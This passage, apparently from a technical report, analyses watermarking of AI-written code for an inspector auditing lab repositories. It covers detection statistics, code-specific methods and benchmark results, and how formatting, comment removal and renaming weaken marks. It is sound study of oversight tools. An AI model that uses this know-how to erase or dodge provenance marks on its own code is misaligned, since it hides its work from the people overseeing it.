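Fixed tokens cause trouble even when the watermark leaves them alone, because an ordinary green-list detector counts them too.

Suppose a commit contains 200 tokens and 40 of them are free, about the same share as in `mean_price`. With δ = 2, about 35 of the free tokens come out green. The other 160 split evenly, which adds 80 more. The detector counts 115 green tokens where it expects 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07:

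z = (115 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 2.1

About one unmarked commit in 60 would score that high by chance, or roughly 170 of the 9,900 unmarked commits in the earlier example. If the detector could leave out the 160 fixed tokens, the same 15 extra tokens would give z = 4.7. Several methods designed for code use this idea.

For a commit of T tokens, of which a share f are free, the same arithmetic gives:

z = 0.75 × f × √T

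If a fifth of the tokens are free, the detector needs about 710 tokens to reach z = 4, or around 70 lines at ten tokens a line. Halving the free share quadruples the required length, to about 2,840 tokens, because z grows only with the square root of the length. If only 5% of tokens are free, the detector needs more than 11,000 tokens.

These figures favor green lists because they assume that the green tokens always hold half of the probability at a free position. If there are only two tokens to choose from, the bonus has no effect half the time, and the required length with a fifth of the tokens free rises from 710 tokens to about 2,760. Under the same conditions, Aaronson's method would need about 1,600 tokens and, averaged over keys, would not make bugs more likely.

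### What happened when researchers marked code

*WaterMod* (2025) compared the same watermarks on news articles and short Python programs, using a small Qwen model. It measured detection as the probability that a marked sample scores higher than a human-written one, so guessing would give 50%. SynthID-Text dropped from 94% on news to 67% on code, and green lists from 81% to 72%. The comparison is rough because the model took the highest-probability token at each step instead of drawing at random, as it normally would with SynthID-Text, and because the programs may have been shorter than the articles.

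In a larger study from Meta, *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite existing text and watermarked the rewriting. The method is meant for documents that have already been written, such as a publisher's books, and it worked well on prose. For code, they used 164 HumanEval solutions averaging 180 tokens and 974 MBPP solutions averaging 80, and ran each rewritten program through its tests.

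In one example, the model rewrote a function that checks whether a number is not prime. It changed `verdict` to `result`, `number` to `n` and `divisor` to `i`, and kept almost everything else. The new version was 57 tokens long and passed its tests. An unmarked function would score as high about once in 300 tries, which is still too often for a repository with thousands of commits.

The researchers tried several watermarks, and Aaronson's Gumbel-max method gave the best balance between keeping the code working and detecting the watermark. They then used it with Meta's Llama models in four sizes, measured in billions of parameters, and at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model's output more random. The detection rates below are for programs that still passed their tests, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

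| Model | Passed at temperature 1.0 | Detected | Passed at temperature 1.4 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama 3B | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| Llama 8B | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| Llama 70B | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The largest model, at 70B parameters, wrote the most reliable code, but its watermark was practically undetectable at every temperature. The 8B model's watermark was easier to detect even when the two models produced about the same share of working programs. At a temperature of 1.2, the 8B model passed 89% of the tests with 11% detected, while the 70B model at 1.4 passed 90% with none detected. Fernandez and colleagues attribute this to the lower entropy of larger models' next-token predictions, which leaves the watermark key less influence over which token is chosen.

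A smaller model isn't always better, though. At the highest temperature, the 1B model matched the 8B model's detection rate, but five out of six of its programs failed. Including the failures would have raised its detection rate to 72%, because broken programs are often repetitive, which inflates the score.

The task also left less freedom than ordinary programming does. A model rewriting a finished function without changing what it does will copy much of it, and a larger model may simply copy more faithfully. An agent writing a new module from a one-line request has more choices to make. The test is therefore a poor guide to the exact detection rate for new code, but it gives some reason to expect that better models will leave weaker watermarks in code unless providers make them sample more randomly.

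### Limits on any possible method

Better engineering can only do so much about this. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, prove a lower bound on the share of marked samples that a detector must miss. Let Q(x) be the probability that the model writes exactly the output x, and let α be the highest false-positive rate that the inspector will accept for any human text. For a watermark that leaves the probabilities of whole outputs unchanged:

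miss rate ≥ Σ max(Q(x) − α, 0)

The sum runs over all possible outputs. Suppose the model answers the request for `mean_price` with the one-line version 90% of the time, and no other version has a probability above 1%. If α is 1%, the detector must miss at least 89% of the model's answers. A person could type the same line, so the detector may flag it for only 1% of possible keys. However the model uses the key, at most 1% of its answers can be both that line and flagged.

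He and colleagues also show that the minimum miss rate drops to 79% if the watermark may distort the model's output by shifting ten percentage points of probability from the common answer to rarer ones. The model then gives those rarer answers more often, which is the same trade-off that Lee and colleagues measured.

A long program is easier to mark, because its total entropy can be large even when most tokens are nearly fixed. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) constructs a watermark for this case. The watermark is robust to edits and undetectable, meaning that no efficient program can tell marked output from unmarked without the key. Earlier schemes with both properties needed more entropy per token as the vocabulary grew. Whatever the vocabulary size, the new one only requires that a constant fraction of the tokens in a sufficiently long stretch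 have at least one bit of entropy each, meaning that the model gave each of those tokens a probability of 50% or less.

The software starts with a secret string of bits that looks random but has enough redundancy for the detector to recognise it after many bits have changed. It also assigns each token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. To write a token, it draws two candidates from the model's probabilities. If one stands for 0 and the other for 1, it writes whichever matches the next secret bit. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random.

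With an even choice between two words, the two candidates differ half the time, and different words have different bits half the time. The software can therefore choose between a match and a mismatch with the secret bit in a quarter of cases. In the rest, it matches by chance half the time, for a total of 5/8. Fixed tokens match only half the time. If a fifth of the tokens are even choices and the others are fixed, 52.5% of the bits match. Even a detector that had the secret string and only counted matches would need about 6,400 tokens to reach z = 4.

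The proof also assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard to solve, which is unproven but a standard assumption in cryptography. It covers edits that replace just under half of the tokens, but only if those tokens are chosen at random. An engineer who wants to erase the mark would choose them deliberately. Mazor and colleagues have a version for deliberate edits, but it needs a less established assumption and tolerates changes to only a tiny share of the tokens. As the share of open tokens falls, the tolerated share shrinks with roughly its fourth power.

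They also point out a limit that applies to every scheme. If each token is an even choice between two words, someone who can change half of the tokens can turn the output into any of about half of all possible outputs. If the mark survives all of those changes, the detector must also flag random text about half the time.

### What changes when an agent writes the code

Much of an agent's work is small edits. To stop `mean_price` from failing on an empty list, an agent might replace `count` in the last line with `max(count, 1)`. The change adds about five tokens, and the agent has hardly any choice about what they are. Similarly, Anthropic says that if Claude corrects only a text's grammar and punctuation, only the corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them to detect it.

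The rest of the project narrows the choice further. An agent that has read the neighbouring files tends to copy their variable names and coding style. If it tries an unusual construction and a test fails, it will rewrite the code until the test passes. It may also be running at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) used a temperature of 0.1 whenever its agents wrote code for GPU kernels, the short programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. At that setting, a 60 to 40 probability split between two tokens becomes about 98 to 2.

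Kernels are the kind of code an inspector of AI research would care about, and *Prior Knowledge or Search?* measures their entropy separately. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, each wrote seven kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPUs. The average entropy per token was 0.058 for the first model and 0.101 for the second. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they equal about 0.08 and 0.15 bits. The lower figure is about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%.

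At 0.08 bits of entropy per token, 200 tokens of CUDA would contain about 17 bits. A false-positive rate of one in 30,000 requires about 15 bits, so a distortion-free watermark would have to use nearly all of the entropy. With the 12% entropy budget from the earlier textGrain example, it would get about two bits. Entropy was higher in TVM IR, a less common way of writing kernels, but still very low at 0.099 and 0.160 bits per token.

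The same experiments suggest that a model's code may vary little even where a programmer would have many options. A programmer writing a kernel can choose how to divide the work between parts of the chip, and the best values depend on the size of the input. The models mostly ignored the size and reused a few familiar values. For matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78% of the kernels.

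These models were writing single kernels from a prompt, without files to read or tests to run. In *HE-SNR* (2026), Wang, Fu and colleagues came closer to real agent work. They collected 500 successful attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in existing software projects, and had two models from the Chinese company Meituan predict each next token. More than 90% of the time, the actual token was the model's first choice. In the commands and code, entropy at those positions was mostly close to zero. Where the model's first choice was wrong, entropy often clustered near 1 bit or 1.58 bits, the values for a choice between two or three equally likely tokens.

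When two tokens are equally likely, the first guess is wrong half the time, so if the first guess is wrong less than 10% of the time, such even choices can make up at most about 20% of the tokens, the same share as in the 200-token example. Wang and colleagues also found that stronger models narrowed some of the hardest choices from about four candidates to three, and that fine-tuning on agent tasks reduced the uncertainty further. This fits the weak marks from the largest Llama model. But the Meituan models scored finished text rather than generating it, and the entropy analysis left out comments and formatting, where a watermark might have had more room. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the entropy of the code that agents write and commit to a repository, so the share of tokens that are free to vary there remains a guess.

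A watermark should be easier to detect in a large addition. Under the green-list assumptions above, a new module of 3,000 tokens, a fifth of them free, would reach about z = 8. An agent may also generate far more text than it commits. *TrajMark* (2026), which proposes watermarking an agent's whole sequence of actions, notes that the submitted code may leave out the agent's exploration, failed attempts, tests and revisions. These could carry a mark too, but an inspector would need the agent's logs to see it.

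An inspector with access only to the repository could test commits together. Twenty marked commits of 200 tokens, each with z = 2.1, would have a combined score of about 9.5. That would be overwhelming evidence that a model wrote some of the code, but it wouldn't show which commits the model wrote. If only five of the twenty were marked, the combined score would fall to 2.4.

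## Watermarking methods designed for code

Methods designed for code try to stop fixed tokens from diluting the signal. Some use entropy or the programming language's grammar to find the tokens where the model had a real choice, and mark and score only those. Others rewrite the finished code or train the model to write in a recognisable way, instead of intervening in the choice of tokens during generation.

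Most studies of these methods measure the damage to the code with pass@1, the share of programming problems that a model solves in a single attempt. The problems usually come from HumanEval and MBPP, and an attempt succeeds only if the program passes all of the problem's tests. Researchers often generate 20 or 40 programs for each problem and average the results, so chance has little effect on the score. The shares of correct programs given earlier for StarCoder are pass@1 scores.

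### Marking only the open choices

Lee and colleagues call their solution SWEET. Before the model writes a token, the software computes the entropy of the choice. If the entropy is above a threshold, the software splits the vocabulary into green and red tokens and adds the usual bonus to the green ones. Otherwise, it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The detector applies the same threshold to the finished code and computes z as usual, ignoring every token whose entropy is below the threshold.

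In the 200-token commit, that leaves the 40 free tokens, about 35 of which are green. An unmarked commit would average 20 green tokens out of 40, with a standard deviation of 3.16, so z rises from 2.1 to 15 / 3.16 ≈ 4.7. An unmarked commit has a less than one in a million chance of having that many green tokens. The detector also needs less code to reach z = 4. With a fifth of the tokens free, it needs about 140 tokens instead of 710, and with 5% free, about 570 instead of more than 11,000.

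The threshold also protects the program. In the last line of `mean_price`, the choice between `/` and `//` has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so SWEET leaves the probabilities unchanged and the risk of the rounding bug stays at 1%.

SWEET can't add choices, though, and only seven tokens in `mean_price` are open. Even if all seven were green, z would be 2.6, and unmarked code would score that high by chance about once in 128 tries.

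The results below are for StarCoder, at a false-positive rate just under 5%. Both methods used settings that allowed a loss of roughly a tenth of correct programs.

| Problem set | Correct, no watermark | Correct, SWEET | Detected, SWEET | Detected, green lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 32.6% | 83.5% | 40.2% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% | 17.8% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.7% | 38.4% | 15.2% |
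| HumanEval in C++ | 29.4% | 26.2% | 81.7% | 60.4% |
| HumanEval in Java | 31.5% | 27.6% | 45.7% | 51.8% |

SWEET was well ahead everywhere except in Java, where it detected less but kept more of the programs working.

The three Python results used an entropy threshold of 1.2. If Lee and colleagues used natural logarithms, that is about 1.7 bits, more than the entropy of an even choice among three tokens. SWEET would therefore have skipped a choice between two equally likely variable names. StarCoder, a model from 2023, evidently made enough high-entropy choices for this to work, but a current agent may not. In the agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the hard choices often clustered near 1 and 1.58 bits, both below 1.7 bits.

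A provider could lower the threshold, as Lee and colleagues had to when they tested a version of StarCoder trained to follow instructions, which had lower entropy. They tried thresholds of 0.2 and below, with bonuses of up to δ = 20. The model wrote whole Python classes averaging 352 tokens. SWEET detected 92% of them, and the share of problems solved within five attempts fell from 14% to 13%. This is encouraging for longer code, although the model solved few of the problems even without the watermark.

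### Estimating entropy without the prompt

SWEET's detector needs the entropy of each token, a measure of how open the model's choice was, but the finished code doesn't record it. The simplest solution is to run the original model over the code and recompute the entropy. But entropy depends on the prompt, which an inspector usually won't have. For example, the agent that wrote `mean_price` had no choice about the function's name because other code already used it. A detector given only the function would treat the name as a free choice.

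Mistakes like this weaken the signal because the detector counts fixed tokens or leaves out free ones. They don't make unmarked code look marked, as long as the detector selects tokens without regard to their colour. Lee and colleagues tried replacing the missing prompt with five generic openings, such as `def solution(*args):`, and averaging the scores. Detection got worse but remained better than with ordinary green lists.

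The inspector would also need the model. Lee and colleagues found that a smaller, related model can be used instead. They estimated entropy for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 using the 7-billion-parameter version, with little loss. However, Meta had trained both on the same data, and a laboratory may not have a suitable smaller version of its best model, or may not want to share one. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Invisible Entropy* that giving a model to a third party for detection could leak it.

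Entropy-weighted detection (EWD) is less sensitive to poor entropy estimates. It gives each token a weight that rises with its entropy, instead of applying a cut-off. Suppose the detector gives the 40 free tokens in the example a weight of 1 and the 160 fixed tokens a weight of 0.1. The fixed tokens then add almost nothing to the random variation, and z is about 4.65, nearly as high as with perfect selection. In tests by Gu and colleagues, replacing the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder with a 1-billion-parameter version lowered EWD's detection rate from 78% to 74.5% on HumanEval and from 68% to 57% on MBPP.

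Invisible Entropy, Gu and colleagues' own method, estimates entropy without the large model. Almost every programmer writes `np` after `import numpy as`, and a model doesn't need to be able to program to predict this. The software converts the preceding tokens back into text and passes the most recent part to a small embedding model, which summarises it as a list of numbers. A small neural network then uses these numbers to predict whether the next token's entropy is high or low. Together, the two networks have 130 million parameters, less than 1% of StarCoder's, and they make the same prediction when the model writes the code and when the detector checks it.

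With this method, pass@1 fell from 33.4% to 29.4% on HumanEval and from 37.8% to 30.1% on MBPP. The detector found 79% of the marked programs on HumanEval and 53% on MBPP, again at a false-positive rate below 5%. That is about as good as SWEET with the full model in the same tests. Gu and colleagues trained the small network on MBPP data, so the HumanEval results better indicate how the method performs on unfamiliar code.

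The software searches for a suitable entropy threshold for each sample. Gu and colleagues argue that this can't affect false positives because z behaves the same way in unmarked code at any threshold. That is true of a threshold fixed in advance, but a detector that tried several thresholds and chose one partly by its count of green tokens would give unmarked code several chances to be flagged. An inspector would therefore have to measure the false-positive rate with the search running.

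SWEET and Invisible Entropy both distort the model's probabilities. SimplexWater and HeavyWater, two watermarks from 2025, are also designed for predictable text but can run with little or no distortion. They choose the tokens' pseudorandom scores so that each token gives a detector as much information as possible. When run without distortion, they are still subject to the limit that Sander and colleagues proved, so nearly fixed tokens provide almost no evidence of the watermark.

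### Using the grammar

*Marking Code Without Breaking It* (Kim, Park and Han, 2025) presents STONE, a method that keeps the watermark out of keywords, operators and other syntax, so the bonus never pushes the model towards the wrong operator. STONE doesn't need to estimate entropy to find these tokens, because a parser, the program that works out the structure of code, can tell a keyword from a variable name. The detector needs the key, the list of syntax tokens and the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, but not the model itself.

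Kim and colleagues argue that entropy is a poor guide because keywords often have the highest entropy, so SWEET would mark the tokens that control a program's logic. However, Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, measured entropy with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that names and literal values had higher average entropy than syntax on every benchmark. Both findings could be right. The body of `mean_price` could begin with `return` or with a variable, so its first token is hard to predict and may be a keyword. But code also has many colons and brackets that are almost certain, which lower the average for syntax.

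A bigger problem for STONE is that many names are fixed too. Of the 39 tokens in `mean_price`, 18 are names, numbers or words in the comment, and only six of those 18 are open. The rest mostly repeat earlier names. In a 200-token commit with the same proportions, STONE would score about 92 tokens, of which about 31 would be open, and z would be about 2.4, barely better than the 2.1 from counting every token.

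This may help to explain a disappointing re-test. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) ran STONE on HumanEval problems after correcting three errors in its published software. It detected 42.8% of the marked programs at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 60.4% at 5%. They attribute this to the shortness of the programs, which must be part of the reason. They were also comparing STONE with their own method, though they gave STONE the strongest bonus that Kim and colleagues had tested. Kim and colleagues reported strong detection with no loss of correctness in their own tests in Python, C++ and Java.

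Yu and colleagues' Grammar-Driven Watermark marks both syntax and names. At each step, a parser determines which tokens could legally come next, and only green tokens on that list get a bonus. Sometimes the parser has to track two possibilities, since `return` may be a complete keyword or the start of a name such as `return_value`. Names and literal values get twice the bonus that syntax gets, and the detector gives them twice the weight.

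The parser prevents illegal code, but not code that is legal and wrong. Suppose the model has written `return` in the last line of `mean_price` and gives `total` a probability of 99% and `count` 1%. With a basic bonus of δ = 2, names get a bonus of 4, which multiplies the probability of a green name by about 55 before rescaling. If `count` is green and `total` is red, the probability of `count` becomes:

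0.01 × 54.6 / (0.01 × 54.6 + 0.99) ≈ 0.36

The function would then return `count / count`, which parses but equals 1 for every non-empty list. The model would make this mistake 7% of the time with an ordinary green list, while SWEET would leave the risk at 1%.

Despite this weakness, the Grammar-Driven Watermark did best in all of Yu and colleagues' comparisons. They ran each method at many strengths and recorded pass@1 and the F1 score, which combines the share of marked samples that the detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. They then averaged F1 over a range of pass@1 values that all the methods could reach. This average shows which method offers the best trade-off between detection and correctness, but not how many correct programs are lost at any one setting. The scores below are for the Qwen model on HumanEval. Beam search generates text by following several likely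 continuations at once and keeping the best, instead of drawing each token at random.

| Method | Random sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 0.745 | 0.832 |
| SWEET | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| EWD | 0.771 | 0.774 |
| STONE | 0.666 | 0.677 |
| CodeIP | 0.805 | 0.730 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.702 | 0.692 |
| Grammar-Driven Watermark | 0.811 | 0.847 |

With beam search, plain green lists beat every method designed for code except the new one, so selecting tokens by entropy doesn't always help. No method scored below 0.666 in any test. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.667 if half the samples were watermarked, so the scale may have a floor near that value, and scores close to it could mean that detection had practically failed. The new method slowed generation by 14%, mostly because of the parser.

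### Marks that carry a message

The methods so far let a detector check whether code was watermarked with a particular key. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a number identifying the model that wrote the code. In *CODEIP* (Guan, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the message determines which tokens are green. A function takes the candidate token, the preceding token and the message, and returns 1 for green tokens, which get a bonus, and 0 for the rest. To read the message, the detector tries every possible message and picks the one that makes the most tokens green.

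CodeIP adds a second bonus based on grammar. A small neural network predicts whether the next item should be a keyword, a name, a number or punctuation, and the bonus makes tokens of that type more likely. In one example, the model has begun a loop with `for i`. The watermark alone would make the model write a colon, which is a syntax error. The network predicts a keyword, and with the second bonus the model correctly writes `in`.

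The network can cause errors of its own, because language models split words in places where a parser would not. If the model writes `range` as `ran` and `ge`, the network may treat `ran` as a complete name, predict punctuation next and make the model more likely to write a colon.

Guan and colleagues tested CodeIP on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, in Java, Python, Go, JavaScript and PHP. Each 200-token sample carried one of about a million possible messages, and the detector recovered the right one 95% of the time on average. Their prompts came without tests, so they measured quality by CodeBLEU, which scores similarity to a reference solution but doesn't show whether a program works. Watermarking lowered the score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The worst case was Code Llama's Python, where it dropped from 22.6 to 12.3.

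Having many possible messages also raises the risk of false positives, because the detector always returns its best match, even for unmarked code. With a million possible messages, the best match on 200 unmarked tokens would typically reach about z = 4.9 by chance. The earlier threshold of z = 4 would be useless here, and a reliable one would have to be well above 5.

Two other methods embed messages as the model writes. *SynMark* (2026) adapts the strength of the bonus to the syntax and gives reliable positions more weight when it reads the message. *MCGMark* (2024), intended for tracing malicious code, avoids code that a user could easily change. It skips the contents of brackets and quotation marks, the rest of a line after `def` or `for`, and whatever follows an equals sign or the start of a comment. These rules make the mark harder to edit out but leave fewer tokens to carry it. In `mean_price`,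 they would exclude at least four of the seven open tokens.

### Rewriting finished code

A provider can also mark code by rewriting it after the model has finished. SrcMarker (2024) trains a neural network to choose variable names and equivalent code structures that together encode a four-bit number. It works on C, C++, Java and JavaScript. RoSeMary (2025) also encodes four bits, but it uses a more capable network and lets someone verify the mark without learning the key.

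Four bits can distinguish only 16 models, and unmarked code matches a given number about one time in 16. An inspector who checked 9,900 unmarked commits for one laboratory's number would get about 620 false matches. Choi and colleagues built a Python version of SrcMarker that read the number correctly in 90% of the smallest files they tried but only 59% of the largest. Their version reads only the first 256 tokens of a file, so the original might do better on long files.

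Choi and colleagues' own method carries 24 bits and needs no training. They illustrate it with a function that checks whether a number is prime:

```python
def check_prime(num_val):
    if num_val <= 1:
        return False
    for i in range(2, num_val):
        if num_val % i == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

After marking, it becomes:

```python
def check_prime(NumVal):
    if 1 >= NumVal:
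        return False
    for i in range(2, NumVal):
        if 0 == NumVal % i:
            return False
    return True
```

The style of a variable name carries two bits: `num_val` stands for 00, `numVal` for 01, `NumVal` for 10 and `NUM_VAL` for 11. Eight pairs of equivalent expressions carry one bit each. For example, `a < b` stands for 0 and `b > a` for 1. The message is a four-character identifier such as "gpt4", at six bits per character, followed by at least eight check bits that help correct errors. The key determines which place in the file carries which bit. In a large file, several places carry the same bit, and the detector takes a majority vote.

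The prime-number function can hold only a few of the 32 bits. The smallest files that Choi and colleagues tested averaged about 40 lines. On 1,750 Python files written by human programmers, GPT-4.1 or Llama 4, the detector recovered every identifier and found none in the unmarked versions.

The reported theoretical false-positive rate is one in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. That would be low enough for any repository, but it assumes that the choices in unmarked code look random, and programmers tend to make the same choices repeatedly. A file that used `num_val` style and the first form of every pair throughout would decode to all zeros, which is the identifier "aaaa". A provider could avoid that identifier, but others close to common coding styles might also cause false positives. With no false positives in 1,750 files, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%.

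Choi and colleagues checked that the marked files were still valid Python, but they didn't run tests on them. They argue that every rewrite preserves behaviour by construction. This is not always so in Python:

- Renaming a function's argument breaks any other file that calls it by name, as in `check_prime(num_val=7)`.
- `x = x + y` creates a new array, while `x += y` usually changes the existing one, along with every other variable that refers to it.
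- On a NumPy array, `x == None` compares each element separately, while `x is None` gives a single answer.

Code for training AI models is full of arrays and named arguments, so a laboratory would need to run its full test suite after marking the code. Any engineer who read the file would also easily notice the odd style. Since the software works on any code, it would mark a file written by an engineer as readily as one written by a model.

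### Training the model to write marked code

*SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the watermark into the model through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. For each programming problem, the model writes up to four programs. Tests measure whether each one works, and a second neural network, the detector, estimates how likely this model is to have written it. The reward is a weighted sum of the test results (60%) and the detector's score (40%), minus a penalty if the model drifts too far from its original behaviour.

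Suppose the model writes these four programs, and ignore the penalty:

| Program | Tests passed | Detector's score | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.30 | 0.72 | +0.03 |
| B | 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | +0.27 |
| C | 50% | 0.95 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| D | 0% | 0.99 | 0.40 | −0.29 |

Training makes programs like B much more likely and programs like D much less likely, even though D is the easiest to recognise. Javidnia and colleagues periodically retrain the detector on the model's latest programs and on code from other sources. Over many rounds, the model learns patterns that the detector can recognise and that don't break the code, without anyone having to specify them in advance.

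The result is close to a style classifier, except that the provider has trained the model to have a recognisable style. The detector doesn't need the prompt or the original model. Unlike with green lists, there is no secret key that would let an inspector calculate the false-positive rate. The inspector would have to estimate it from samples of human code, and the rate might differ for the engineers at a particular laboratory.

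Javidnia and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with SWaRL and compared it with SWEET, green lists and EXP-Edit on HumanEval, MBPP and versions of both with stricter tests. SWaRL had the highest pass@1 of the watermarking methods and state-of-the-art detection. It also solved more problems than the same model without a watermark, but this doesn't show that watermarking improves code, because most of the reward was for passing tests and the unmarked model hadn't had that extra training. A fairer comparison would give the unmarked model the same training without the detector's part of the reward.

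In *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models*, Guo and Cheng (2025) also use training, but to learn where a mark can go. Their method analyses program structure to find components that have substitutes, then biases the model's choice among the alternatives.

### The methods compared

The costs below come from different models and settings, so they don't give a ranking.

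| Method | Where the mark sits | What the detector needs | Languages tested | Cost in correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | high-entropy tokens | key, and the model or a close relative | Python, C++, Java | HumanEval 33.4% to 32.6%; MBPP 37.8% to 33.8% |
| Invisible Entropy | tokens predicted to have high entropy | key and a small network | Python | HumanEval 33.4% to 29.4%; MBPP 37.8% to 30.1% |
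| STONE | tokens outside the syntax | key, tokenizer, list of syntax tokens | Python, C++, Java | reported as preserved |
| CodeIP | all tokens, guided by predicted type | key, tokenizer, set of possible messages | Java, Python, Go, JavaScript, PHP | not measured; CodeBLEU usually fell |
| Grammar-Driven Watermark | legal tokens, mainly names and values | key, tokenizer, list of syntax tokens | Python, Java, Go | depends on strength |
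| Choi and colleagues' method | naming style and equivalent expressions | key and a parser | Python | not measured; all files parsed |
| SWaRL | the model's learned habits | trained detector | Python | none, but the marked model had extra training |

### What the benchmarks leave out

Human solutions to the problems in HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000 average 57 tokens. Guan and colleagues rejected HumanEval and MBPP as too short to carry their watermark. Each problem asks for a self-contained piece of code, with no surrounding project to determine names or style. The longest samples in any of these evaluations were single-file solutions to programming-contest problems in the study by Choi and colleagues, where the largest group averaged 463 lines. None of the evaluations covered a whole repository or an agent's changes to one.

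This could make the methods look better or worse than they would in a laboratory, since some commits are much longer than a HumanEval solution and some are much shorter. But the models in these tests were small, mostly 1.5 to 15.5 billion parameters, so they probably left more room for a watermark than a current coding agent would.

A distorting watermark would also be more likely to break longer code. On HumanEval, SWEET broke about 2.4% of the programs that would otherwise have worked. If the same risk applied independently to every 57 tokens of a 3,000-token module, the watermark would break the module about 70% of the time. An agent would catch many of these errors by running tests, then write new watermarked code to fix them. A single-attempt score like pass@1 doesn't measure how much time this would take or how many errors would remain undetected.

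Most of the detection rates above also allow a false-positive rate of up to 5%, which is far too high for a repository. A more useful test would have a current agent work on real repositories with the watermark on, then try to detect its commits at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

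## What survives formatting, refactoring and rewriting

Code rarely enters a repository exactly as a model wrote it. A formatter adjusts the spacing, an engineer trims the comments, and a reviewer asks for clearer variable names. Someone may also refactor the code, changing its structure or names while keeping its behaviour the same. These routine edits make software easier to maintain, but they can weaken or erase a watermark even if nobody is trying to hide the code's origin.

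A repository keeps every committed version of a file, so an inspector can still check last year's commit for a mark after a dozen later refactorings, unless someone has altered the history. The edits that matter are those made before the first commit. These can be extensive, since many teams run a formatter on every commit and engineers often tidy up an agent's code before committing it.

### How much one edit costs

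OpenAI announced in October that text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, would carry the textGrain watermark by default in the EU. In the company's tests on 400-token passages of prose, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much evidence each edit destroyed. If the false-positive rate was 1%, as in OpenAI's other tests, and the scores follow a normal curve, the average marked passage scored about 3.7 standard deviations above chance before editing, 2.7 with a tenth of the words changed, and 1.4 with a quarter changed. The lighter edit therefore removed about a quarter of the evidence and the heavier one nearly two-thirds, which is roughly what would happen if each replacement spoiled three tokens instead of one. The likely reason is that each token's pseudorandom numbers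 depend on the tokens before it, so changing one token also spoils the next few.

A false-positive rate of 0.01% would suit an inspector better. At that rate, even in prose, the same scores would give detection rates of about 50% without editing, 16% after the lighter edit and 1% after the heavier one.

### Automatic formatting

Formatting changes only the layout of code, but layout is made of tokens too. Suppose an engineer moves `mean_price` into a class, which indents every line by another four spaces. If we count each line break and the indentation after it as one token, as before, seven of the function's 39 tokens change. All seven were fixed, so they carried no evidence themselves, but three of the function's seven open tokens (`#`, `total` and `count`) come straight after them. A detector that works out the green list from one preceding token now gets the wrong list for those three,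 and a detector that uses four preceding tokens gets the wrong list for all seven open tokens.

A provider could avoid this by leaving spacing out of the calculation, both when the model writes the code and when the detector checks it. Choi and colleagues' detector reads their mark from the syntax tree, a diagram of the program's structure. The tree doesn't record spacing, blank lines or comments, so changing them can't affect the mark.

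None of the main studies measured formatting alone on a token-based watermark, but the re-test of STONE by Choi and colleagues hints at its effect. They rewrote eight kinds of expression, one kind at a time, and each time the detection rate fell from 42.8% to between 39.5% and 39.6%. Some of these expressions are common and others are rare, so the eight edits would be unlikely to lower detection equally. A more likely cause is a step the tests shared, such as parsing each program and printing it again, which in Python usually removes comments and standardises spacing. If so, light reformatting lowered the detection rate by about three percentage points in these tests.

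### Removing comments

Comments hold four of the seven open tokens in `mean_price`, so deleting them removes more than half of the places a mark could be. In *Code Acrostic*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 164 problems in HumanEval. They ran each detector on the model's whole answers and then on the code alone.

| Method | Detected, whole answer | Detected, code only |
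|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 24.4% | 17.1% |
| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% |
| EWD | 87.2% | 20.7% |
| Code Acrostic | 85.4% | 34.8% |

The whole answers contained more than comments. In the example Lin and colleagues print, the model adds a paragraph below the code explaining how it works. An engineer who copies the function into a file leaves that paragraph behind, and most of the evidence in this test was in the part that would not be copied. The right-hand column is therefore closer to what an inspector would find in a repository.

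SWEET and EWD probably lost the most because they rely on high-entropy tokens, which are common in ordinary English. Code Acrostic, Lin and colleagues' method, marks a token only if the one before it is on a secret list of "cues", tokens that many different tokens can follow, according to counts from a separate collection of text. This kept more of the mark in the code, and the share of correct programs fell only slightly, from 53.1% to 51.2%. The method still missed nearly two-thirds of the marked programs. Lin and colleagues used the same threshold for all four methods and don't give a false-positive rate alongside these results, so detection rates may be even lower at a threshold strict enough for an inspector.

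### Renaming variables

Once the comment is gone, the only open tokens left in `mean_price` are the first appearances of `total`, `count` and `price`. If an engineer renames all three, none of the model's free choices remain.

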